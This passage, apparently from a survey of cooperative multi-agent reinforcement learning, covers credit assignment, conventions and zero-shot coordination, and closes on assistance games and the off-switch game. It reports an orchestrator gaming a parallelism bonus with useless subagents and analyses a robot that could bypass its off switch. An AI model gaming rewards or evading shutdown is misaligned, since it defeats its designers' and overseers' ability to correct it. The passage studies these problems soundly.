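In the example with two robots, the four combinations of actions earn 0, 1, 10 and 11. The sum can match all four only if robot 1's network gives sorting a value 1 higher than waiting, and robot 2's network gives good loading a value 10 higher than bad loading. Training needs every agent's history and action in one place, but no reward other than the shared one. After training, each agent can choose the action with the highest value in its own network, and together these choices maximize the sum.

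In a range of two-player maze tasks, value decomposition did better than both independent learners and a central learner. Sunehag and colleagues also expected it to ease the coordination problem that Claus and Boutilier had found. But no sum of individual values can represent the climbing game, because the value of A depends on what the partner plays. If the agents try all nine combinations equally often, the closest sum predicts a reward of −9.2 when both play A and 8.8 when both play C, while the true rewards are 11 and 5. The agents would then choose C. Later methods such as QMIX and QTRAN combine the agents' values in more flexible ways.

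In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, which uses a *counterfactual baseline*. A central network, the critic, estimates the value Q(s, a) of each joint action a in state s. The credit for agent i's action is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b).

The sum is the average value of the actions b the agent could have taken, weighted by the probability that its policy πᵢ chooses each one. If robot 1 sorts half the time and robot 2 loads well, sorting earns a credit of 11 − (0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 10) = 0.5, and waiting earns −0.5. The credits are the same when robot 2 loads badly. The critic replaces a simulator, but during training it needs the state and every agent's actions. The credits are only as accurate as the critic's estimates.

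All three methods deal with spurious rewards, but none gives the weaker soccer player a reason to practice, because a shot really does earn the team 0.25 fewer goals than a pass.

### How widely to share a reward

Designers can also make credit assignment easier by sharing the reward among fewer agents. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) study agents that divide their individual rewards equally within their team, and find that adding teammates helps learning up to a point and then hurts it.

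An environment with two places shows how sharing rewards equally helps. Visiting the first turns on a signal but earns nothing. Visiting the second earns a reward r if the signal is on, after which an agent has to turn it on again. An agent without teammates gets nothing when it turns on the signal, so it has to connect that action with a later reward. In a team of n agents, it gets at least r/n as it turns on the signal if a teammate is collecting a reward at that moment. This is more likely when it has more teammates.

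As a team grows, each agent's own action has less effect on the reward it receives. Suppose every agent earns 1 or 0 depending on its own choice, the team splits the total equally, and the agent's teammates choose at random. In a team of five, the agent's choice changes its share by 0.2, and its teammates' choices make that share vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a team of 101, these figures are about 0.01 and 0.05, so the agent needs about 25 times as many tries to recognize the better choice.

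Radke and colleagues measure this by how much an agent's action reveals about the reward that will follow, beyond what its state already reveals. They call an environment *information sparse* if this amount is close to zero on average, or if it hardly varies across combinations of state and action. By their analysis, a large enough team can make an environment information sparse even if its agents could have learned well alone. Larger teams also performed worse than smaller ones in their experiments. But the best team size depends on the environment, and members of a smaller team no longer have a reason to help the agents outside it.

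### Hidden gifts

Sometimes an agent benefits from an action it can't see, as when a neighbor leaves a parking space free. Malenfant and Richards built a small task around such "hidden gifts" in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), and published a revised version of the paper with further experiments in 2026.

Two agents move around a grid that contains two locked doors but only one key. Each agent sees the nine squares around it and can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open its own door. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors are open within 150 steps. Only the reward of 1 is shared, but the agents' interests do not conflict, because an agent gains nothing by keeping the key after using it.

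When two agents each have a door to open but share one key, the best plan is for one agent to open its door and then drop the key for the other. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it. Giving the key away is also hard to learn because it earns nothing at the time and helps only if the partner finds the key and uses it. If an untrained partner would do this 2% of the time, the gift earns the giver on average only 2% of the resulting reward. Even an exact difference reward would be small at first, so the giver would get little learning signal until its partner is competent.

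Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, all with some memory of earlier observations. The simplest was a *policy gradient* method, which makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards than expected. Two others, MAPPO and IPPO, add a limit on how much each update can change the policy. Each algorithm had ten runs, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random:

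| Algorithm | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Value decomposition, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN | They never dropped the key, and they earned little even from their own doors |
| MAPPO, SAF | They opened their own doors but almost never dropped the key |
| IPPO | They kept dropping the key, but one agent did so more often as the other did so less often |
| COMA | They occasionally dropped the key but did not open both doors |
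| Policy gradient | They occasionally dropped the key and sometimes opened both doors |

The researchers then gave four of the algorithms more information. When they told each agent whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key, COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and the policy gradient method all still did worse than random agents. But when they showed each agent its own last action, the policy gradient agents opened both doors much more often than random agents. They could now remember dropping the key and connect this with the later reward. The other three algorithms still failed.

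The successful agents had lacked information about themselves. The original task left out their own past actions, which are part of an agent's local history in a standard Dec-POMDP. The other three algorithms received the same information but did not benefit, so their failure must have had another cause. Malenfant and Richards suspect that methods with shared value estimates mix one agent's rewards with noise from the other. They also suggest that the limit on policy updates may hinder MAPPO and IPPO, but they do not establish this.

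The policy gradient agents' success rate still varied a lot. Malenfant and Richards analyzed the task mathematically and derived a correction for the fact that the shared part of one agent's reward depends on the other's changing policy. A simpler version, *self-correction*, uses only the agent's own policy, because both agents have the same best policy. With 26,000 episodes, all the policy gradient variants reached fairly high success rates, and self-correction's varied the least. LOLA, an earlier method that accounts for how the partner will learn, reached a similar median success rate but was less stable. It also requires access to the partner's policy, whereas self-correction requires knowledge of which part of the reward is shared.

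The success rate also fell when the researchers varied which agent moved first in each episode, so the agents probably relied on a fixed order. All these results come from two agents in a tiny grid who could not talk to each other. Malenfant and Richards note that agents with a language could agree on a gift beforehand.

### An idle agent that can read everything

In language-model teams, one agent can be idle even when nothing is hidden. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, in which a single language model plays two roles. A planner breaks a math problem into steps and monitors progress, while a reasoner does the calculations. They take turns, and both can read the whole conversation. The training reward depends only on the final answer, and every turn receives the same credit.

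To measure how much a turn mattered, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and checked how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, the planner's and the reasoner's turns both had a substantial effect. During training, the reasoner's effect rose slightly and then fell toward zero. The reasoner often summarized or copied the planner's words, or left its turn blank. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterward. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised it to 75.6%. Across seven math benchmarks, ReMA averaged 52.0%, compared with 55.1% for the same model trained to work alone.

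Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss function. The training method, multi-turn GRPO, makes several attempts at each problem and gives each one an *advantage*, which is positive if its reward was above the average for that problem. It then averages over the attempt's T turns, so each turn has a weight of 1/T. Suppose two attempts begin in the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/6 in the longer one, so the shorter attempt has three times the influence on what the model learns to do next. Early in training, attempts with an idle reasoner were consistently shorter, so this weighting could reinforce idleness even though being idle earned no extra reward.

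This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say that the weighting also favors short attempts over long ones when both fail, but their formula gives short failures a larger weight and so discourages them more strongly. The overall effect therefore depends on whether short attempts tend to succeed or fail.

Their own system removes the 1/T weighting, rewards turns that influence the next one, and trains the reasoner to discard its earlier work when a fresh start would help. It averaged 58.4% on the seven benchmarks. Its accuracy on the OlympiadBench problems was 52.3%, which fell to 47.9% when the researchers restored the weighting and to 45.3% when they removed the reward for influence. Correcting the loss function therefore helped but was not enough on its own. Rewarding influence carries a risk, because a misleading turn can influence the next one as much as a useful turn can.

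### Kimi's agent swarm

An additional reward can also create idle agents. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct an "agent swarm", in which an orchestrator divides a task among subagents that work in parallel. In the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the reward for the orchestrator is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

The last term measures how well the swarm did the task. The other two are bonuses meant to prevent particular failures:

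- In *serial collapse*, the orchestrator does all the work itself, which Kimi's announcement describes as a common failure. An orchestrator that is still bad at dividing tasks may do better alone, so it never learns how to delegate. The bonus r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents.
- In *spurious parallelism*, the orchestrator collects that bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task in a meaningful way. For instance, if each subagent earned a bonus of 0.02 and a right answer earned 1, fifty useless subagents would be worth as much as a right answer. The bonus r_finish rewards completed subtasks instead.

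The orchestrator itself created the useless subagents, so better observations would not prevent spurious parallelism. The bonus was badly chosen, and r_finish has a similar weakness, because a subagent can easily complete a trivial task. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only r_perf counts by the end.

Moonshot also limits the number of *critical steps*, which are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose the main agent takes one step to delegate 30 steps of searching. If three subagents do 10 steps each, the total is 11 critical steps. If one subagent does 28 and the other two do 1 each, the total is 29. Adding ten idle subagents to either arrangement would not reduce the total.

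During this training, Moonshot freezes the subagents and updates only the orchestrator. The final result is a poor guide to how each subagent should change, because a correct answer may include bad work by some of them and a wrong answer may follow good work by most. The orchestrator is then the only learner and can treat the subagents' reports as observations from a stable environment. It can't mistake a subagent's progress for its own, as robot 1 did with robot 2. But the subagents can't learn to work better with the orchestrator.

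On broad search tasks, the swarm scored 79.0% on a combined measure of precision and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison tests the whole system, so it does not show how much the bonuses or the freezing contributed. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page from August 2026, describes the same training method for a later version with up to 300 subagents.

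### Whether training together is worth it

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained all the roles together and gave every role the same reward for a correct final answer. They compared three ways of organizing a team, on math and coding problems, with three sizes of the Qwen3 model. The roles either shared one policy or had a separate policy for each type of role, for 36 combinations in total.

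Training improved all 36 teams. The following table shows the results on math problems for the middle-sized model, with 1.7 billion parameters and separate policies:

| Team | Accuracy before training | Best accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|
| A generator, and an evaluator who can ask for revisions | 28.7% | 57.6% |
| Three voters, and an aggregator who chooses or combines their answers | 31.2% | 50.9% |
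| An orchestrator, three workers, and a synthesizer who writes the final answer | 32.1% | 55.5% |

Zeng and colleagues compared the three teams with teams made of copies of the model that had trained alone, placed in every role without any training together. Only the generator and evaluator with separate policies did better by training together, on math at every model size and on coding at the two smaller sizes. The copies matched or beat the second and third kinds of team. All three teams do appear to have benefited from training together when compared with the same model working alone, which went from 25.9% to 49.9%.

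The evaluator and generator succeeded by learning complementary habits. The evaluator learned to send back answers that the length limit had cut off, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. But much of the advantage came from the extra length that a second turn allowed. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule of retrying every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator. A single trained model with a higher length limit also closed most of the gap with the pair.

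When every voter is rewarded for the group's final answer, a voter who answered wrong still gets credit if the group is right. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues rewarded each voter for its own answer instead, but the voters still ended up less accurate than the model trained alone. Imprecise credit widened this gap late in training but did not create it.

The training procedure also caused problems when all roles shared a policy. The loss function averaged over the tokens in each output, so a token in a 200-token verdict would have 20 times the weight of one in a 4,000-token solution. On math problems, the roles that made the final decision wrote much shorter outputs, so they had a disproportionate influence on the shared policy, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. In a test with voters, weighting the roles by output length made the shared policy learn almost as fast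 as separate policies, but its accuracy later declined, as it had with separate policies.

Teams with separate policies had a different problem. Their three voters shared one policy, but the training software updated it three times in every training step, once for each voter. At the two larger model sizes, the policy became unstable and accuracy on math problems fell after its peak. Combining the three updates into one delayed the decline, and the team finished with higher accuracy than the model trained alone. Zeng and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations only once and used small models, so the explanations they tested with further experiments are more reliable than small differences between teams.

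Few language-model teams learn from the effect of a particular message. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collected 84 papers and systems up to May 2026. Only two assigned credit to individual messages, and only one of those explicitly estimated what would have happened without a given message.

In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), the main agent gives each subagent a short brief and sees only its final report, not its search. A verifier first checks that the report covers the brief and that the evidence supports it, and sends the report back if either check fails. This can stop a bad report from affecting the final answer, but it does not measure how much a good report contributed.

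## Conventions that earn the reward without using observations

A team can earn a high shared reward even if its members make little use of what they observe. If partners behave predictably, agents can rely on that predictability instead of their observations. This does not show in the reward until a partner or the situation changes.

### What a hint can mean

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, each player sees their partner's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to build a stack of each color in ascending order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint, which points out all the cards of one color or one number in the partner's hand. The game ends early after three misplayed cards, and the highest possible score is 25.

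Suppose your partner points out that one of your cards is green. What you can infer depends on how the two of you play:

- **Grounded policy:** You rely only on the literal content of the hint, so you know that the card is green and nothing more.
- **Useful convention:** You have agreed to give color hints only for playable cards, so you also know that you can play the card now. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, use this example to contrast grounded information with conventions.
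- **Arbitrary convention:** The meaning has nothing to do with the content. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a "blue" hint means that the partner should play the leftmost card. "Red" could have served just as well.

An arbitrary convention can be very useful to partners who share it, but a stranger cannot work it out from the rules of the game.

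Hu and colleagues call a policy "grounded" only if an agent following it infers nothing from a partner's choice of action. In the wider sense introduced earlier, which only requires actions to depend on what the agents observe, even the "blue" convention is grounded, because your partner has to look at your cards before giving the hint.

### Four agents that predict one another

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces a small task, the Prediction Game, to test whether agents use their observations. Four agents form a ring. At every step, each agent chooses an action and predicts the other three agents' current actions. It observes only its two neighbors' previous actions. The shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions, so the agents seem to need a good model of one another.

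The researchers trained agents with and without memory of earlier steps. They also trained "blind" versions of both, which received no observations at all, not even of their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four learners with partners that followed a fixed rule:

| Agents | Four learners | Two learners, two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
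| Observations, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind agent without memory receives the same input at every step, so it can't respond to what its partners do. It can still score above 9 if all the agents become easy to predict. For example, if each agent always plays the same action, the others can learn to predict it without observing it. The agents did settle into specific patterns like this.

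The sighted agents relied on similar habits. Tessera and colleagues measured the *mutual information* between observations and actions, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was low compared with the possible maximum, and so was the mutual information between memory and actions.

Each fixed partner cycled through actions, repeating each one for a few steps, and started every episode at a random point in the cycle. An agent that watched its neighbors could have learned the pattern, but the sighted agents did no better than the blind ones. If only the learners' predictions count, a score near 5 is roughly what two learners would get by still predicting each other correctly and guessing the fixed partners' actions with a one in four chance of being right.

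Agents can fail with a new partner for reasons other than a convention. In a popular cooking game, agents often fail with unfamiliar partners, and *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that most of these failures occurred because the agents ended up in situations they had not practiced. The fixed partners in the Prediction Game also produced unfamiliar observations. The stronger evidence for a convention is that the agents hardly used their observations even with their original partners, and that blind agents did almost as well.

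In a final experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents with the two fixed partners from the start. Agents with memory learned to identify each partner's position in its cycle and predict its next actions. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The mutual information between observations and actions was now much higher, and so was the mutual information between memory and actions. The same kinds of network could therefore learn to use observations and memory, but did so only when their partners were unpredictable.

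The Prediction Game has no hidden state other than the agents' own behavior, so four learners that all become predictable have solved the task as the reward defines it. Tessera and colleagues therefore blame the design of the task more than the learning algorithm.

### Winning battles by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used benchmark, had a similar flaw. Each agent controls one army unit in a battle against the video game's built-in AI. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that observed only the time step and their own identity number. On some maps these agents won as often as agents with the usual observations. On others they won less often but still did well, and they failed to learn a good policy on only four maps.

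This was possible because every battle on a map began with the same units in the same positions, and little after that was random. If the starting state and the effects of all actions are certain, the team can predict everything that will happen, so some optimal joint policy is a fixed sequence of actions.

Ellis and colleagues randomized the units and their starting positions in their new version of the benchmark, so a memorized sequence of actions no longer works. But a task tests cooperation only if one agent sees something that matters for a teammate's decision and that the teammate can't see or infer, and randomness alone doesn't guarantee this. They therefore added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so that agent's behavior has to direct the others to the target.

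### An audit of 37 tasks

*Remembering the Markov Property* covered only a few benchmarks. The same researchers' later paper, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), examined 37 tasks from seven groups. It trained agents using IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, and measured what the resulting policies depended on.

One diagnostic simply compares the rewards of agents with and without memory. The other five use mutual information. For example, *history–action relevance* measures how much an agent's history matters beyond what it sees now:

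I(history; action | current observation) / H(action | current observation).

Here H is the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know the current observation, and I is the part of that uncertainty that the history removes. A value of 0.1 means that the history removes a tenth of it. A related measure covers how well the current observation alone predicts the action. The other three concern links between agents, and the table shows how often the researchers found them:

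| Question | Tasks where the answer was yes |
|---|---|
| Do agents with memory earn more, and does their history affect their actions? | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Does one agent's private information help predict a teammate's action? | 26 of 37 (70%) |
| Are simultaneous actions linked beyond what current observations explain? | 24 of 37 (65%) |
| Does one agent's past help predict what a teammate does next? | 30 of 37 (81%) |

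Such measures can be above zero by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode, recalculated the measures, and counted a link only if the original value was higher than the average after shuffling.

History affected the agents' actions in all 37 tasks, but memory increased the reward in only 16. In the other 21, agents could do about as well by reacting only to their current observations. Memory helped in all 12 StarCraft-style tasks and all three tasks in a simple particle world. It also helped in one of five tasks in which several agents control parts of a robot's body, but not in Hanabi or any of the 16 cooking layouts.

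These results describe what two standard algorithms learned, not what the tasks require. A stronger algorithm might find a use for memory in Hanabi, for instance. Memory also lets an agent count time steps, so some of its advantage in the StarCraft-style tasks might come from replaying a sequence of actions, as in Ellis and colleagues' experiment, rather than from remembering observations.

### The same algorithm with different information

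The three particle-world tasks show how much the information structure affects what agents learn. Tessera and colleagues used MAPPO with memory in all three:

- In *Simple Reference*, two agents each have to reach a goal that only the other can see, and they can send each other detailed messages. The goal information is available at every step, so the agents mostly react to what they currently observe. History removed only about 6% of the remaining uncertainty about their actions.
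- In *Speaker–Listener*, a speaker that cannot move sees the goal and guides a listener that can move but does not see the goal. The message channel is much narrower. The influence of one agent's past on the other's actions was the strongest of the three tasks, removing more than 15% of the uncertainty. The agents' own history mattered only moderately, at about 10%.
- In *Simple Spread*, the agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages. They have to work out from one another's movements who is going where. Their own histories and their teammates' private information mattered more here than in the other two tasks.

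Memory improved performance in all three tasks, but the agents used it in different ways. A designer who wants agents to pay attention to one another can therefore change what they can observe or communicate without changing the algorithm.

### Other-Play

Agents usually learn in *self-play*, practicing with the same partners they will have later. Researchers use *cross-play*, pairing agents from separate training runs, to test whether their conventions work with anyone else. Success with a new partner without joint practice is called *zero-shot coordination*.

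*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they each earn 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. Agents in self-play learn to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1, but two agents from separate runs have only a one in nine chance of choosing the same one, so they earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one they can tell apart from the rest, so they could both choose it and earn 0.9 every time.

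Other-Play removes the assumption that the partner chooses in the same way between options that are equivalent. It works as follows:

1. The designer lists the *symmetries* of the task, which are ways of relabeling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, for example, you can swap the names of any two colors.
2. In each practice game, each agent gets its own random relabeling, so what one agent sees as blue may be green to the other.
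3. The agents then learn in the usual way to maximize their average reward over all these relabelings.

Training maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over the symmetries φ, where J is the expected reward and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabeling. A code that gives blue a special meaning now fails in most practice games, so training does not favor it.

In the lever game, Other-Play scores 0.1 lower in self-play but about 0.79 higher with a stranger. In Hanabi, SAD, a leading self-play method, scored 23.97 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. With Other-Play, the self-play score was barely lower, at 23.93, and the cross-play score rose to 15.32. When the agents also had to predict which of their cards were playable, the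 cross-play score was 22.07 with Other-Play and 17.65 without it.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. They scored an average of 15.75 with an Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 deals and tied on two. The participants were few and not experts, but none knew how either bot had learned to play.

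Other-Play does not prevent all arbitrary conventions. Some agents still learned to use any color hint to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colors does not affect this convention, because every color hint means the same thing. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn some of them.

The method does seem to tolerate differences in how people program it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 implementations in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents from separate runs of the same implementation averaged 4.89 when playing together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85.

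### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning removes a different assumption, that the partner's past actions followed a known code. The agents interpret the past as if their partner had acted at random, but they plan for a competent partner in the future. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a starting policy, usually one that picks every action at random.
2. Work out what an agent should believe about the hidden state if everyone had followed the starting policy so far. A green hint from a random player reveals that the card is green, but nothing about whether it is playable.
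3. Find the best action given this belief, assuming that everyone will follow the new policy from now on.
4. To allow more inference, repeat the process with the new policy as the starting policy.

Hu and colleagues show how this works in a toy game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1.

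In self-play, the agents learn to use the light and earn 10. But half the runs learn that "on" means cat and the other half that it means dog, so two agents from separate runs earn either 10 or −10. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then earn 0 on average, so Bob declines and gets 0.5. Alice can instead earn 1 by ending the game, or 5 by removing the wall, which subtracts 5 but lets Bob see the animal and guess correctly for 10. All runs learn to remove the wall, so agents earn 5 whether or not they trained together.

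Alice's assumption about Bob's future actions matters too. If she expected him to keep acting at random, removing the wall would seem like a waste, and her best choice would be to end the game. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained as a best reply to a random partner ended the game.

The following table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column is for play with a bot trained to imitate people:

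| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Because level 1 agents ignore anything a partner's choices might imply, they score about three points lower in self-play than agents from the other methods. Level 2 agents make up most of this difference. They interpret a hint as coming from a level 1 player, who tends to share facts useful for the next move, so they can infer more than the hint's literal content without inventing a code.

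In theory, Off-Belief Learning produces a unique policy from a given starting policy, so separate runs should agree. This guarantee applies to games in which players take turns. If two players act at once, the designer must first put their actions in an order, and that order can affect the policy. In the toy game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels, where small errors had built up.

### Newer methods

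A simpler method also works well in Hanabi. Many learning algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards agents for acting randomly so that they keep exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) made this bonus much larger than usual in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. The extra randomness makes it harder for agents to commit to an arbitrary code, so the code never becomes reliable enough to be worth following. After training, the agents always choose the action with the highest probability under their policy.

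In two-player Hanabi, increasing the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. Forkel and colleagues' own version of Off-Belief Learning reached 24.30 in cross-play. They prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealized form of training always leads to the same joint policy, which treats equivalent options alike.

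That policy may be a poor one, though. Suppose that removing the wall in the cat and dog game subtracts 8 instead of 5 from the team's reward, still leaving 2. With a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary codes, Bob acts too randomly for removing the wall to be worthwhile, so Alice ends the game for a reward of 1. Similarly, in Yokai the bonus had to be so large that the agents could hardly learn anything.

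Removing arbitrary conventions can also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. For example, if several objects in a game are interchangeable, two agents may have no basis for choosing the same one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this by using shared attention as a signal.

Language models offer another approach, because they can read a description of the task and reason about what an unfamiliar partner might do. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues asked models to write policies as computer programs. The models could test a program only in self-play but were told to make it work with partners that someone else had developed. In one version of Yokai, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 6.6 and 4.8 for Other-Play. The models also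 had the highest cross-play scores on all six layouts of a newer cooking game in which the players see different things.

Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written set of conventions that people use in Hanabi. When paired with a bot that follows the same conventions, the resulting programs did better than earlier zero-shot methods. A convention that is impossible to guess can therefore still work with a new partner if both sides can read it beforehand.

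But language models can also invent conventions that other agents don't share. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), models played the cat and dog game by choosing each action directly. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog. Several models, including Qwen3-Max-Thinking, switched the light on for either animal, so the signal carried no information. Two smaller models chose the safe option of removing the wall.

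When Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 almost always switched the light on, and the share of games in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to 5%, even though the information might have helped the models settle on one code. Giving the models a shared set of written principles for coordination worked better, and they consistently chose the safe option. Chirra and colleagues' better results may be due to newer models, repeated testing of each program, or both. But newer models are not always better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

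### When a convention becomes degenerate

An arbitrary convention may be fine if partners never change. In the cat and dog game, two agents that share a code for the light earn 10, while agents that play safe earn 5. The code is the team optimum, and a developer who always deploys the same pair would give up half the reward by forbidding it. Similarly, a fixed sequence of actions may be fine in a battle that never varies.

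Ignoring observations can make a team more robust to faulty sensors. When Tessera and colleagues added noise to agents' observations, performance fell less in Simple Reference than in Simple Spread, where actions depended more on current observations.

The code becomes less useful as unfamiliar partners become more common. Suppose a share p of Alice's partners know the code and the others are equally likely to read the light either way. Using the light then earns 10p on average, while removing the wall earns 5 with anyone who guesses what they see, so the code is better only if more than half of the partners know it. Retraining one of two robots separately, or replacing one with a person, may reduce p to zero even if the task stays the same.

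A convention is degenerate if the designer needs the team to work with partners who do not share it, or to respond to something in the environment that it does not account for. Robots that take turns in a warehouse aisle on a fixed schedule may never need a new partner, but their convention is still degenerate if people sometimes walk through the aisle, even if nobody did during training.

A convention can also be degenerate when neither the partners nor the world change, because the reward may measure agreement when the designer wanted something else. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) describes this problem in simulated agents that are supposed to form opinions from signals they receive. If the agents are rewarded for conforming, they can earn the reward by all agreeing on the same initial guess before receiving any signal, which defeats the purpose of the simulation.

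Designers can check for these conventions before deployment by pairing agents from separate training runs and by changing the situation while keeping the partners the same. They can also train a version of the team that receives no observations. If it earns almost as much reward as the team that does, the reward gives the agents little incentive to use their observations.

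## When a person and an AI share a reward but see different things

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI form a team with one shared reward, but only the person knows the goal that the reward depends on. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) writes this reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ is the person's goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. If you put a cup under the coffee machine, a household robot might infer that you want coffee and fetch the milk.

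Researchers first called this model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out its three principles: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it ultimately has to learn them from human behavior. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define a general version as a two-agent Dec-POMDP in which the person also knows θ. Finding the best joint policy is therefore as hard in the worst case as it is for other teams. The main question in this literature is whether an AI that shares a person's reward will let that person stop it.

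### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U and the robot does not. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

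Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once earns 1 on average. A rational person allows the action only when it is worth 4, so waiting earns 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

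Waiting helps because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would just randomly pick between acting and switching off, and the robot could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

The result also assumes that only the robot lacks information, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The robot does not know the person's preferences, while the person is assumed to know everything that matters for the decision. But a real AI might have read a million lines of code that the person has never seen.

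### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2024 paper and let each side see something the other does not. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI's help. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

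| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code earns 0. The AI can run the code, drop it, or ask the person, but the person cannot tell from the request which kind of code the AI has.

If the AI always asks, the person has to give the same answer for both kinds of code. The person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

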